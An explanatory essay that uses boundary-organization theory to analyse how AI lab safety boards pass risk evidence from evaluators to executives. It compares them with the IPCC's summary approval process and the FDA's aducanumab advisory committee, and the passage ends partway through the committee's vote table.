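# How AI lab safety boards mediate between technical staff and executive decisions

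## Boundary organizations and the place of a safety board in an AI company

AI safety boards are standing bodies at companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They review evidence about a model's risks and then advise on, approve or stop a decision about it, most often the decision to train it further or release it. The term covers bodies made up of employees, bodies made up of company directors, and Anthropic's trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company. Many of these boards apply a safety framework, a published policy in which the developer ties capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability in a model) to required safeguards and states who decides.

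Safety boards exist because the people who understand the evidence about a model's dangers are not the ones who decide whether to release it. Evaluators, the staff who test a model for dangerous abilities, have no authority to hold back a product. Executives do, but they lack the time, and usually the training, to check what the evaluators tell them. Governments have faced the same problem for much longer with drugs, air pollution and the climate, and scholars have developed theories about the institutions that try to address it. The central idea is the boundary organization, an institution that works between two groups, usually scientists and decision-makers, and is accountable to both. A safety board inside a company may not qualify as one, though it appears to.

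### Knowing and deciding

In *Between Politics and Science*, the political scientist David Guston (2000) treats the gap as a problem of delegation, using principal-agent theory from economics. A principal who cannot do a task engages an agent who can, but the agent knows more about the work and may want something different out of it. The principal therefore cannot easily tell which agents are suitable, which economists call adverse selection, or whether the chosen agent is doing what was agreed, which they call moral hazard. The usual remedies are incentives and monitoring, and both cost money.

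Guston gives the example of Major John Wesley Powell, the director of the US Geological Survey, who told a congressional commission in 1884 that legislators could not directly control scientific work by law because researchers had to keep modifying it as they went. Powell was right, but he used this as a reason to leave scientists alone. Guston thinks politicians should instead have asked how they could satisfy themselves that the work was honest and useful.

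In an AI company, the chief executive is the principal and the evaluators are agents. The chief executive is in turn an agent of the directors, who usually know even less. Guston describes representative government as a similar but longer chain, running from voters to representatives to agencies to researchers.

Guston also argues that the agent has the same kind of problem, because a researcher has to demonstrate integrity to a patron who cannot follow the research. An evaluator with an alarming and correct result is in that position. Principal-agent models mostly focus on the risk that the agent will shirk or cheat. In a company, the principal's motives need as much scrutiny as the agent's, because a chief executive with a launch date and a competitor has reasons to prefer reassuring evidence.

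### Drawing the line between evidence and policy

For evaluators to judge only how dangerous a model is, and executives only how much danger to accept, someone must draw a line between the two questions. Sociologists of science have doubted for forty years that anyone can draw such a line permanently. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities, leaving aside the philosophers' question of what makes it distinctive. In this practice, which he called boundary work, scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart from another activity, and so gain authority or resources or protect their autonomy. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as factual and useful when its rival was religion, and as abstract and pure when its rival was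 engineering.

Gieryn's most relevant case dates from 1982. Members of the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and the Department of Defense had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences responded by separating basic university research from technology. It argued that the harmful leaks came from equipment sales and espionage, so the government should leave university research unrestricted. Yet when the panel turned to funding, it linked the two, stressing that American technological leadership rested on basic research. Gieryn does not accuse the panel of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied, but interests guide which of these descriptions people choose.

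Technical staff and executives in an AI company can both draw the line between science and policy to their own advantage. Evaluators who say that they only measure risk and that others decide whether to ship protect their independence, but also excuse themselves from blame for the launch. An executive who calls a risk estimate speculative moves it from science into opinion, where an executive's opinion counts for more. Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, found that scientists, officials and interest groups throughout American rule-making all used the language of boundaries to claim the right to interpret the evidence.

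Jasanoff's best-known work on the subject, *The Fifth Branch* (1990), examines how the committees of scientists that advise US regulatory agencies shape federal policy. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she writes that a key insight of the book is that advisers and officials settle the boundary between science and policy in the course of giving and taking advice. According to Guston's account of her cases, policy-making became harder where the participants insisted on a clean separation and easier where they deliberately blurred it. Part of the reason is that the committees have to use judgment. Jasanoff observes in *Judgment Under Siege* (2005) that risk assessments typically have no single correct outcome on which everyone agrees, and a committee must give advice anyway.

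A blurred boundary can make a committee's work easier without making it better, however, since the work also goes smoothly when the committee lets the launch schedule influence how it reads the evidence. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, names two dangers of a loose boundary, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics, meaning that one side unthinkingly copies the other's norms. He also complains that Jasanoff's cases, though instructive, don't explain how to reproduce the right amount of blurring.

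### Objects that both sides can use

Groups can cooperate across such a boundary without agreeing. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for theories of evolution and habitat, and to get it he depended on hobby collectors, trappers who wanted cash, and a university administration that wanted to serve California. These people never came to share a theory, but they worked with the same specimens, field notes and maps. Star and Griesemer call these boundary objects, meaning things flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize as the same thing. Maps of California, for example, showed campsites and trails for the collectors and ecological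 zones for the biologists, within the same outline of the state.

A capability threshold works as a boundary object. Evaluators treat it as a result on a set of tests, with error bars, while executives treat it as an event that triggers duties and costs. Both groups can plan around the threshold for years without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A safety framework is more than a single boundary object. It resembles what the sociologist Joan Fujimura calls a standardized package, which combines a set of boundary objects with common methods and is firm enough to change how both groups work.

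The standard form, one of the four types of boundary object in the Berkeley study, could remove information that a risk report needs. Grinnell gave collectors a form to fill in for every animal, and Star and Griesemer list the deletion of local uncertainties as one advantage of such forms. This helps a biologist comparing thousands of specimens, who does not want each trapper's doubts, but technical staff's doubts may be the main finding of a risk report.

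### Guston's boundary organization

A boundary object works only as long as everyone agrees to use it. Guston proposed that an organization could stabilize the boundary instead, and his first worked example was an office of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that handles patents and licences. Politicians wanted commercial results from the government's medical laboratories, and scientists wanted to get on with research. Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, argued that the office kept the boundary stable by serving both groups successfully as their agent. Patents helped because they could both establish a scientist's priority and give politicians a result to count.

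The criteria appear most plainly in the record of a workshop held in December 1999, Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. A boundary organization meets three:

- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
- It involves participants from both sides of the boundary, together with professionals who mediate between them.
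- It stands at the frontier between science and politics and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

The theory of boundary organizations depends mostly on double accountability. A boundary organization is supposed to be stable because it answers to two opposed authorities that both need what it produces, whereas other organizations protect themselves by keeping outside authorities at a distance. Neither authority can take control of it without the other noticing.

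Two of the workshop's cases show such a hold, one through funding and the other through personnel decisions. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, was set up when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry did not trust each other's research. Each side contributed about $3 million. An independent board, chaired by the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, appointed one committee to choose and oversee the studies and another to criticize the results, and the institute published the criticism together with the study. In the second case, a state college employs the county educators who bring agricultural research to American farmers, but an elected county committee helps to set their programme and can recommend that the college hire or fire them.

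### Credible, salient and legitimate advice

A well-designed organization can still produce advice that nobody uses. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) offers three criteria for judging the advice itself. Advice is credible if its audience thinks it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on the decision-maker's choice and arrives in time. It is legitimate if the audience regards the process behind it as fair and as having considered the relevant interests. Because these judgments depend on the audience, the same document can meet the criteria for one reader and not for another. Advice must also reach a minimum level on each criterion, and exceeding one does not make up for falling short on another, so credible and legitimate studies go unread when they don't address a question that decision-makers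 have.

Improving one quality often weakens another. If decision-makers help to frame the question, the answer will be more useful to them, but outsiders will suspect that they also influenced the result. If experts isolate themselves to protect their credibility, they lose track of what the decision requires. Including more participants can make a process fairer but make the science look political. An evaluator who sits in on launch meetings learns which result would change the plan, but colleagues then have reason to question the evaluator's next result. A longer test is more credible, but it is not salient if it ends after the launch.

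According to Cash and colleagues, people who cannot assess credibility directly judge it by proxy, from the process, the experts who took part and the record of the organizations involved. This is the most troubling part of the analysis for a safety board, because a chief executive who relies on an internal board is also judging by proxy. The executive relies on the board's reputation instead of the evidence, even when the board has misread that evidence.

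Their fieldwork gives the test some support. In south-west Nebraska, a local water district and a county extension agent brought farmers, state managers and federal hydrologists together to model a shrinking aquifer. The farmers and managers supplied the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and the scientists kept control of the modelling and its peer review. Several Texas districts had no such intermediary. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the models that might have persuaded their constituents. The contrast is only suggestive, since Texas and Nebraska also differ in other ways. The group repeated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) and added that experts and decision-makers hold different norms about what counts as reliable evidence and how to express uncertainty. *Volcano alert level systems*, which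 applies the group's work to eruption warnings, reports that the work is based on more than 30 case studies.

### Doubts about the theory

Guston's account requires two recognizable sides, each with its own authority. Bernstein and Compagnon (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, doubt that international policy has them. They find that the boundary metaphor does not match how the people involved actually interact. Their criticism also has some force for AI companies, where a head of research may have trained as a scientist, manage the evaluators, own shares and sit in the meeting that approves the launch. It is hard to say which side of the boundary such a person is on. Guston could reply that he always called the boundary provisional, and that negotiating it is the organization's daily work. But an organization with two lines of accountability still needs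 two distinct parties to answer to.

The founding texts are also biased towards success. The 1999 workshop aimed to explain the mechanisms behind "successful relations" between policy and science, and Guston called it a plausibility probe, not a test of the hypothesis. The cases do include some disappointments. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found the Health Effects Institute's research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness, or credible but not salient in Cash and colleagues' terms. Still, cases chosen for their success reveal little about how boundary organizations fail.

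Guston's definition of success is a further weakness. He considers a boundary organization successful when it pleases both principals, but a safety board could please both the evaluators and the executives while approving a dangerous model, if both groups had made the same mistake. Pleasing both principals also does not guarantee survival. Guston illustrates his idea with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and earned the respect of both parties by answering to both. A new Republican majority still abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

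### How a finding travels through a company

Companies differ, but a release decision usually involves four parties. Evaluators test the model and write up the results. An internal advisory group of senior staff reads the report and recommends for or against release, or asks for more safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process and in some companies can stop a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is the internal advisory group and the Safety and Security Committee is the board committee.

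In a hypothetical case, evaluators estimate a 10 to 40 percent chance that criminals will get around a model's safeguards and use it in a serious cyberattack within a year of release. The estimate is a range because one analyst expects the company's monitoring to catch most attempts and says 10 percent, while another expects attackers to learn to avoid the monitoring and says 40. Two more weeks of testing with outside hackers would show which analyst is right.

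The report template has one field for the risk, so the evaluators enter "10 to 40 percent" and put the disagreement in an annex. Readers of the main text will take the range for ordinary imprecision around 25 percent. The safety framework requires the advisory group to say whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its members decide that expanded monitoring would bring the risk to the lower end of the range, and they write that the safeguards are sufficient provided the expanded monitoring is running at launch. Their answer leaves out the estimate and rests on a value judgment that a 10 percent chance of a serious attack is tolerable. The chief executive receives a one-page summary of a dozen launch matters, which lists "safeguards sufficient" without the condition. The directors' committee then hears that the advisory group found the safeguards sufficient after reviewing the model and that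 the chief executive approved the release, so the directors cannot tell that there was anything to decide.

Each person in this story shortens the text honestly for a busier reader, which makes it more salient but removes some of what made it credible. Suppose the benefit of release is 20, the harm of an attack is 100, and the two analysts are equally likely to be right. If the true chance of an attack is 10 percent, release is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it is 40 percent, release is worth 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −20. Releasing at once is therefore worth −5 on average, and cancelling is worth 0. Testing for two more weeks, and then releasing only if the lower figure proves right, is worth half of 10, or 5, minus the loss from the delay. Waiting is the best choice as long as that loss is less than 5. The chief executive who reads "safeguards sufficient" doesn't know this option exists, because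 recognizing it depended on knowing why the range was wide.

### Who pays the board

The chief objection to calling a safety board a boundary organization is that one of the two sides controls it. The company's leadership appoints the members of an internal advisory group, and the company pays them. It also employs the evaluators, who are supposed to be the other principal. The board has no equivalent of the Health Effects Institute's equal funding from two sides or of the elected county committee. On a strict reading of double accountability, the board fails to qualify, and it is stable only in the way that any department is while its employer is satisfied with it.

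Guston's own examples are looser than his criterion, though. The patent office of the National Institutes of Health is part of a government agency. The Office of Technology Assessment belonged to Congress and answered to Democrats and Republicans, who were both on the political side. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the concept to the organization's own staff, who manage the committees. If these qualify, then whether a body is a boundary organization depends on whether each side can penalize it for failing that side, and not just on who employs its staff.

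Evaluators have some power of this kind, since they can refuse to lend their names to a conclusion, resign, or speak in public, and a company that competes for scarce researchers has reason to care. But these measures are suited to a crisis, whereas the county committee can exert influence in any ordinary year. A resignation also removes the person who understood the problem. A committee of directors is better protected from the chief executive, who answers to the board, but it may have no direct contact with the technical staff. A company also cannot safely rely on professional conscience. In *Watching the Watchers* (2013), Jasanoff examines the common assumption that science advisers are ultimately accountable to science itself, and asks who ensures that they are. The wider scientific community cannot do this inside a company, because much of the evidence is confidential.

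An internal board can translate and mediate like a boundary organization without having the independence that is supposed to keep such an organization honest. How independent it is depends on who can remove its members, whether evaluators can reach it without going through their managers, and whether it has decision authority (the power to approve, delay or stop an action) or can only advise.

### Five ways to fail

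Breakdowns in the chain need separate names because they call for different remedies. A bypass is a decision made without the review that should have come first. In the invented case, a bypass would have occurred if the company had put the model on sale before the advisory group met. An override occurs when the decision-maker hears the advice and acts against it without an adequate public reason. Executives are entitled to disagree with their advisers, but unless they state a reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the disagreement was considered or commercial.

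Dilution occurs when a finding loses its force or its stated uncertainty on the way to the decision-maker, as happened with the 10 to 40 percent range. Capture by appointment happens earlier, when the decision-maker shapes the advice by choosing or removing the advisers, for instance by leaving out anyone likely to side with the analyst who said 40. This can happen even when every later document is accurate and every procedure is correct.

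In an information gap, staff know something that the reviewing body never hears, hears late or cannot assess. Suppose the evaluators knew that the final model was more capable than the version they had tested, but the advisory group did not. The group's recommendation would have been wrong no matter how carefully it preserved the range. Outsiders can easily mistake information gaps and dilution for overrides. If the model in the example later caused harm, critics would probably accuse the chief executive of ignoring a warning, but replacing the chief executive would not change the template or the one-page summary.

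## How scientists and governments approve the IPCC's summaries

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), government delegates go through a summary of climate science line by line to find wording they all accept, with scientists who wrote the underlying report in the room. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, established the panel in 1988. It now has 195 member countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (ways of limiting it). The panel completed six assessments between 1990 and 2023.

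The IPCC has no authority over climate policy, and its authors are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments set climate policy elsewhere. Inside the panel, their power is over the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of each report and the part negotiators and journalists actually use.

### From outline to approval

Under procedures amended in October 2013, the IPCC endorses texts at three levels (IPCC, 2013). Approval means delegates have discussed and agreed a text line by line. Adoption means they have endorsed it section by section. Acceptance means they consider the text a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject but have not negotiated it. Delegates approve the summary but only accept the chapters, which must carry a notice on the cover that the working group has not approved them in detail.

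A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. They can therefore limit what the report covers before it has any findings, and some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage.

Governments and observer organizations next nominate authors, but the working group's bureau, a committee of climate experts elected by the governments, makes the selection. The bureau may also pick people whom no government nominated. This partly protects against capture by appointment. The bureau's choices can annoy governments, and in March 2026 Russia complained that the latest selection had been unfair to it.

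The lead authors write a first draft, in which they must identify competing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft, and each government sends a single set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not be authors or reviewers of the same material. They must make sure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the report describes any significant scientific disagreement that remains, in an annex if necessary. The review editors cannot impose a change, because the lead authors keep responsibility for the text. But the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

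The working group's co-chairs, who are scientists, draft the summary alongside the chapters. After governments submit another round of written comments, delegates meet to approve it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that 107 governments took part in the six-day Berlin session that approved the mitigation summary, and that the authors gave short presentations to help delegates follow the material. Once a working group has approved its summary, the full panel can note disagreements but cannot change the wording.

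### What authors can and cannot block

Under the IPCC's procedures, approval means that the summary is consistent with the facts in the full report. The coordinating lead authors, who are in charge of the chapters, "should be consulted" to ensure this. The rules don't mention a veto, but in practice the consistency requirement gives the authors something close to one, because a delegate who wants softer wording has to find support for it in a chapter that the delegates did not write. If the authors say the chapter doesn't support it, the co-chairs cannot let the wording pass without breaking the panel's rule, so the delegates have to find other wording or drop the sentence.

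The approval process is weakest against deletions, because a summary can omit a finding and still be consistent with the chapters. Authors can block false statements, but they have no equivalent power to stop governments from deleting true ones. Because the IPCC works by consensus, a few determined governments can hold up a passage until the others give in.

Authors may also change the chapters after acceptance where this is necessary to make them consistent with the summary, provided they list the changes in writing. This can be legitimate, because a week of questions from delegates may expose an ambiguity that the reviewers missed. But it also means that scientific chapters can be changed to match a negotiated summary. The main safeguards are that the authors make the changes themselves and that the panel sees the list.

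### How doubt gets into the summary

IPCC authors must express uncertainty in calibrated language, a fixed set of terms with agreed meanings. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2014) describes two scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. When authors can put a probability on a finding, they add a likelihood term, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66 percent or "very likely" for at least 90 percent. Each finding also has a reference to the chapter section supporting it.

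This kind of label is part of the sentence, so delegates approve it along with the rest of the wording. A delegate who wants to change "medium confidence" to "low confidence" has to propose it in front of the people who made the judgment. IPCC authors must state their doubts, whereas the museum forms in Star and Griesemer's study removed the collectors' doubts. Under the same rule, the evaluators in the invented cyberattack case would have had to write something like "low agreement" beside their range of 10 to 40 percent. The chief executive might then have asked what the analysts disagreed about.

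The vocabulary helps only with uncertainties that the authors have assessed, so it does little when they omit something from the calculation because they do not know how to assess it, as happened with the ice sheets in 2007.

### Ice sheets and the 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2007) on the physical science projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the last decade of the 21st century. Most of the projected rise came from the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently observed such acceleration, but the models could not reproduce it.

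*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, *Science*, 2007), in passages that Grist reprinted, objected that the new range for sea-level rise was narrower than the 2001 assessment's range of 9 to 88 cm and had a lower upper end, even though scientists had since learned that ice sheets could change faster than their models allowed. The 2001 summary had included a numerical estimate of what West Antarctica might contribute after 2100. The 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The chapters discussed the limitations, but Oppenheimer and colleagues found that such caveats were often cryptic in the summaries or missing from them, and that readers focused on whatever number remained.

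Oppenheimer and colleagues compared the sea level case with that of the ozone layer. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected ozone depletion with models that omitted certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Assessments played down this gap until 1985, when researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which the omitted reactions turned out to explain. Oppenheimer's group thought that IPCC authors could have used other methods where the sea level models failed, such as systematically asking experts for their estimates.

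A reply in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of these statements misleading and rejected the charge that a rush to consensus had led the working group to understate the risk. The published summary gives the reply some support. It labelled the range as excluding rapid changes in ice flow, and stated that the upper end would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow increased in step with temperature and that "larger values cannot be excluded". The increase would bring the upper end to 69 to 79 cm, not far below the figure from 2001, but few readers do that addition themselves. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart for a general audience, shows the extension as a separate bar, which is roughly what the summary needed.

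The governments were not to blame for this, because the number had lost the largest uncertainty before any delegate saw it. The IPCC (2007) chapter described the ranges as the spread of model results and said that their likelihood could not be assessed. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later used interviews and documents to study why the earlier consensus on West Antarctica broke down, in a paper whose abstract appears in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. They attributed the change partly to new science and partly to how the IPCC had selected authors and organized their work. Dilution can thus begin among the technical staff, who may prefer a number they can defend to one that includes every uncertainty.

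### Emissions by income group in 2014

Governments did cause material to be cut from the 2014 mitigation summary. The draft that the authors brought to Berlin sorted countries into four income groups (high, upper middle, lower middle and low) and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Governments were due to conclude a new climate agreement the following year, and the figures drew attention to the rapid growth of emissions in China and other large middle-income economies. Delegates could not agree on the material, so it was cut. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that compared a leaked draft with the approved version, called this one of the most conspicuous cuts. It also pointed out that the information remained in the full 16-chapter report, though the summary is what people see.

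The report's authors disagreed about what had happened. Shreekant Gupta, a coordinating lead author, criticized the omissions in The Third Pole, an environmental news site. He cited newspaper reports that developing countries feared industrialized countries, which they hold historically responsible for climate change, would use the graphs to their advantage. PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), from the Potsdam research institute of the working group's co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer, announced a set of articles in *Science* in which leading authors reviewed the session. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi saw the episode as a reason to classify countries on a firmer analytical basis. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha stressed that the way authors present emissions data also has political implications, so it was too simple to say that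 politicians had suppressed the facts.

Dubash and colleagues have the stronger argument about the figures. The same emissions can be grouped by current income, by the 1992 climate convention's division between developed and developing countries, by total emissions since industrialization, or per person. Each grouping is accurate, but each makes a different set of countries look responsible. The scientists had made a choice with political consequences and presented it as description. Still, deleting the material was a poor remedy, because it left policymakers with less information about where emissions were growing. Delegates could have asked for a second grouping beside the first. The scientists could not use their power over misstatements to prevent the deletion, because nothing in the shortened summary was false.

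### The glacier error and the reforms

The IPCC's most damaging error was in a part of the report that governments do not negotiate. The chapter on Asia in the 2007 report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, and no sound research supported it. The claim got through both rounds of review. It did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, but when the IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, it reflected badly on the whole assessment.

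The IPCC then invited the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to examine its procedures. In a guide to how the IPCC writes its reports, Hicks and Ward trace a number of improvements to the council's report, published at the end of August 2010. The council judged the assessment process successful overall but asked for stronger review editors, a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee to run the organization between sessions. It also criticized the use of calibrated language, because some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute.

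Governments adopted changes over the next few years, including revised procedures agreed in Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011). Author teams must now check the quality of every source they use, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources. There is also a formal correction process, in which anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which passes the claim to the current co-chairs. If the original authors deny the error, a small review group examines the passage, and an independent committee of at least three experts may then examine it too. The process covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so critics cannot use it to reopen judgments they dislike. If the authors and the current leadership cannot agree on a correction, the panel can publish a "Contested Erratum", a notice that the dispute is unresolved.

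### Why governments approve the text at all

The argument for keeping government approval after Berlin, rather than letting the scientists write the summary alone, is that approval makes the findings hard for governments to disown. A government whose delegates have agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it in a negotiation as the opinion of foreign academics. Oppenheimer and colleagues credit the first assessment with helping to bring about the UN climate convention, and the second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. They also argue that this benefit has shrunk, because once governments accept the basic science, another declaration of consensus is less useful to them than a full account of what might go wrong.

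Governments' commitment is also looser than the defence implies. According to Third World Resurgence, a magazine with a developing-country perspective, many delegations in Berlin recorded conditions and reservations before accepting the underlying mitigation report. Still, readers learn more from a recorded reservation than from silence, because they can see who objected.

Since January 2024, governments have failed to agree on when the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment should appear. The sixth failure came in October 2026 in Addis Ababa. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting, one camp wants all three reports in time for the global stocktake of 2028, when countries formally review their progress under the Paris Agreement. Another camp wants at least one report later, and India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among its most vocal members. Bomzan (2026),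 in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four schedules still under discussion, with the first report due in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029.

Both camps can appeal to the three qualities of useful advice, since later reports would be less salient and hurried ones less credible and legitimate. Kenya, for example, has asked for substantial review periods with gaps between them. But a government that cannot change a finding can also gain by delaying it until after the decision it was meant to inform.

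The dispute nearly stopped the panel's work, because countries began to reject budgets that implied a schedule they opposed. At an online session in early December 2026, they agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than 10 African countries had been able to take part. Countries deferred the schedule to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC said in a press release that work on all planned products would continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical-science group, calling the release "misleading" because it left out how difficult the conditions were. Work on the reports continues, and the IPCC reports that experts reviewed the first draft of the physical-science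 report between 10 August and 2 October.

### What a company could copy

Like the IPCC, an AI developer could base a short summary on a fixed technical report. Evaluators would finish and sign the technical report before anyone drafted the summary for executives, and every sentence in the summary would cite a section of the report. Documents such as Anthropic's Risk Reports could serve as the technical report. After signing, only the evaluators could change the technical report, and they would have to list each change, as IPCC authors do.

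A company could also give the evaluators an explicit veto over misstatement, which the IPCC has only by implication. Checking a one-page summary against a report would take only an hour or so. In the invented case, an evaluator with a veto would have sent back the line "safeguards sufficient" because it omitted the condition about monitoring. The disagreement between the two analysts is harder to protect, because a summary can omit it without stating anything false, as the Berlin summary omitted the income groups. To prevent such omissions, the evaluators would need the right to add findings as well as strike them, perhaps limited to a few sentences so that they had to choose what mattered most.

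The IPCC's pace would not suit AI developers. Its assessments have come five to nine years apart, and a single review round lasts longer than many companies would be willing to delay a model's release. A developer could shorten the rounds but would lose much of the outside scrutiny that makes the IPCC's chapters credible.

A company also could not reproduce the effect of nearly 200 governments with conflicting interests. When an oil exporter proposes to weaken a sentence, the delegate of a low-lying island has a reason to object, and each knows that the other must agree. A chief executive who prefers a milder summary has no such opponent. The only people likely to object are the evaluators, who work for the chief executive, whereas the IPCC's authors are volunteers whom the panel does not pay.

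## The FDA's advisory committees and the approval of aducanumab

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Its outside advisers vote in public, and the agency then makes its own decision. This arrangement is looser than the IPCC's, where scientists and governments have to agree on a single text. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although seven months earlier none of the 11 advisers who considered it had accepted its main trial as primary evidence that it worked.

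### How a committee works

An FDA advisory committee consists mostly of medical and scientific experts from outside the agency, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. Permanent members usually serve for several years, and the FDA adds temporary voting members for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. The agency therefore has some influence over who votes, though less than it would have by replacing a whole panel, as the EPA has done. Federal law bars members from matters in which they have a financial interest, unless the FDA grants a waiver because it needs their expertise.

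Before a meeting, members receive briefing documents that summarize the evidence, normally one from the company and one from the FDA's reviewers. At the meeting, both sides present their case, members of the public may speak, and the committee discusses and votes. With rare exceptions, meetings are open to the public. The FDA sets the agenda and writes the questions, although the chair can suggest others. The agency says it seriously considers the advice, but it is free to reject it.

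### Two trials with opposite results

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid beta plaque, a build-up of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two identically designed trials, Study 301 and Study 302, in 2015. The company stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. In the fuller data available after that decision, patients on the drug declined more slowly in Study 302 but not in Study 301.

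According to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, Biogen argued that Study 301 failed because its patients had received less of the effective dose overall, and that those who received the most had responded much like patients in Study 302. This was plausible, but Biogen found the pattern after seeing the results, and anyone who searches a failed trial for a group of patients who did well has a good chance of finding one.

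The FDA usually requires two well-controlled trials, as its *Draft Questions* (2020) for the committee explained, though one large trial with very strong results may be enough. Suppose a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that both trials do so is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06 percent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975², or about 4.9 percent. A regulator who counts only the successful one of two trials therefore applies a much weaker test than the two-trial rule, and a weaker one than a single trial.

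### How the FDA prepared the committee

In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) reports at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two over the following year. FDA statisticians took part at first. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the data did not amount to substantial evidence of effectiveness, and around October the working group stopped inviting the statisticians.

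The FDA's neuroscience office then replaced the usual two briefing documents with a single one, which it drafted with Biogen. Only the cancer office had done this before, nine times. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after drafting started. At one point the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written into Biogen's part of the document. An internal FDA review later found that the document had not given the statisticians' view equal weight and appeared to favour approval.

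This dilution did not work. Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, presented a separate analysis to the committee. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, reported that Massie found "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study. Panel members repeatedly referred to this analysis, even though, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported, the FDA's lead reviewer had given the drug a glowing assessment earlier that day.

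### The vote on each question

The committee voted on four questions on 6 November 2020. The counts below come from *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general.

| Question, in the order of the vote | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
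| Does Study 103, an earlier and smaller trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

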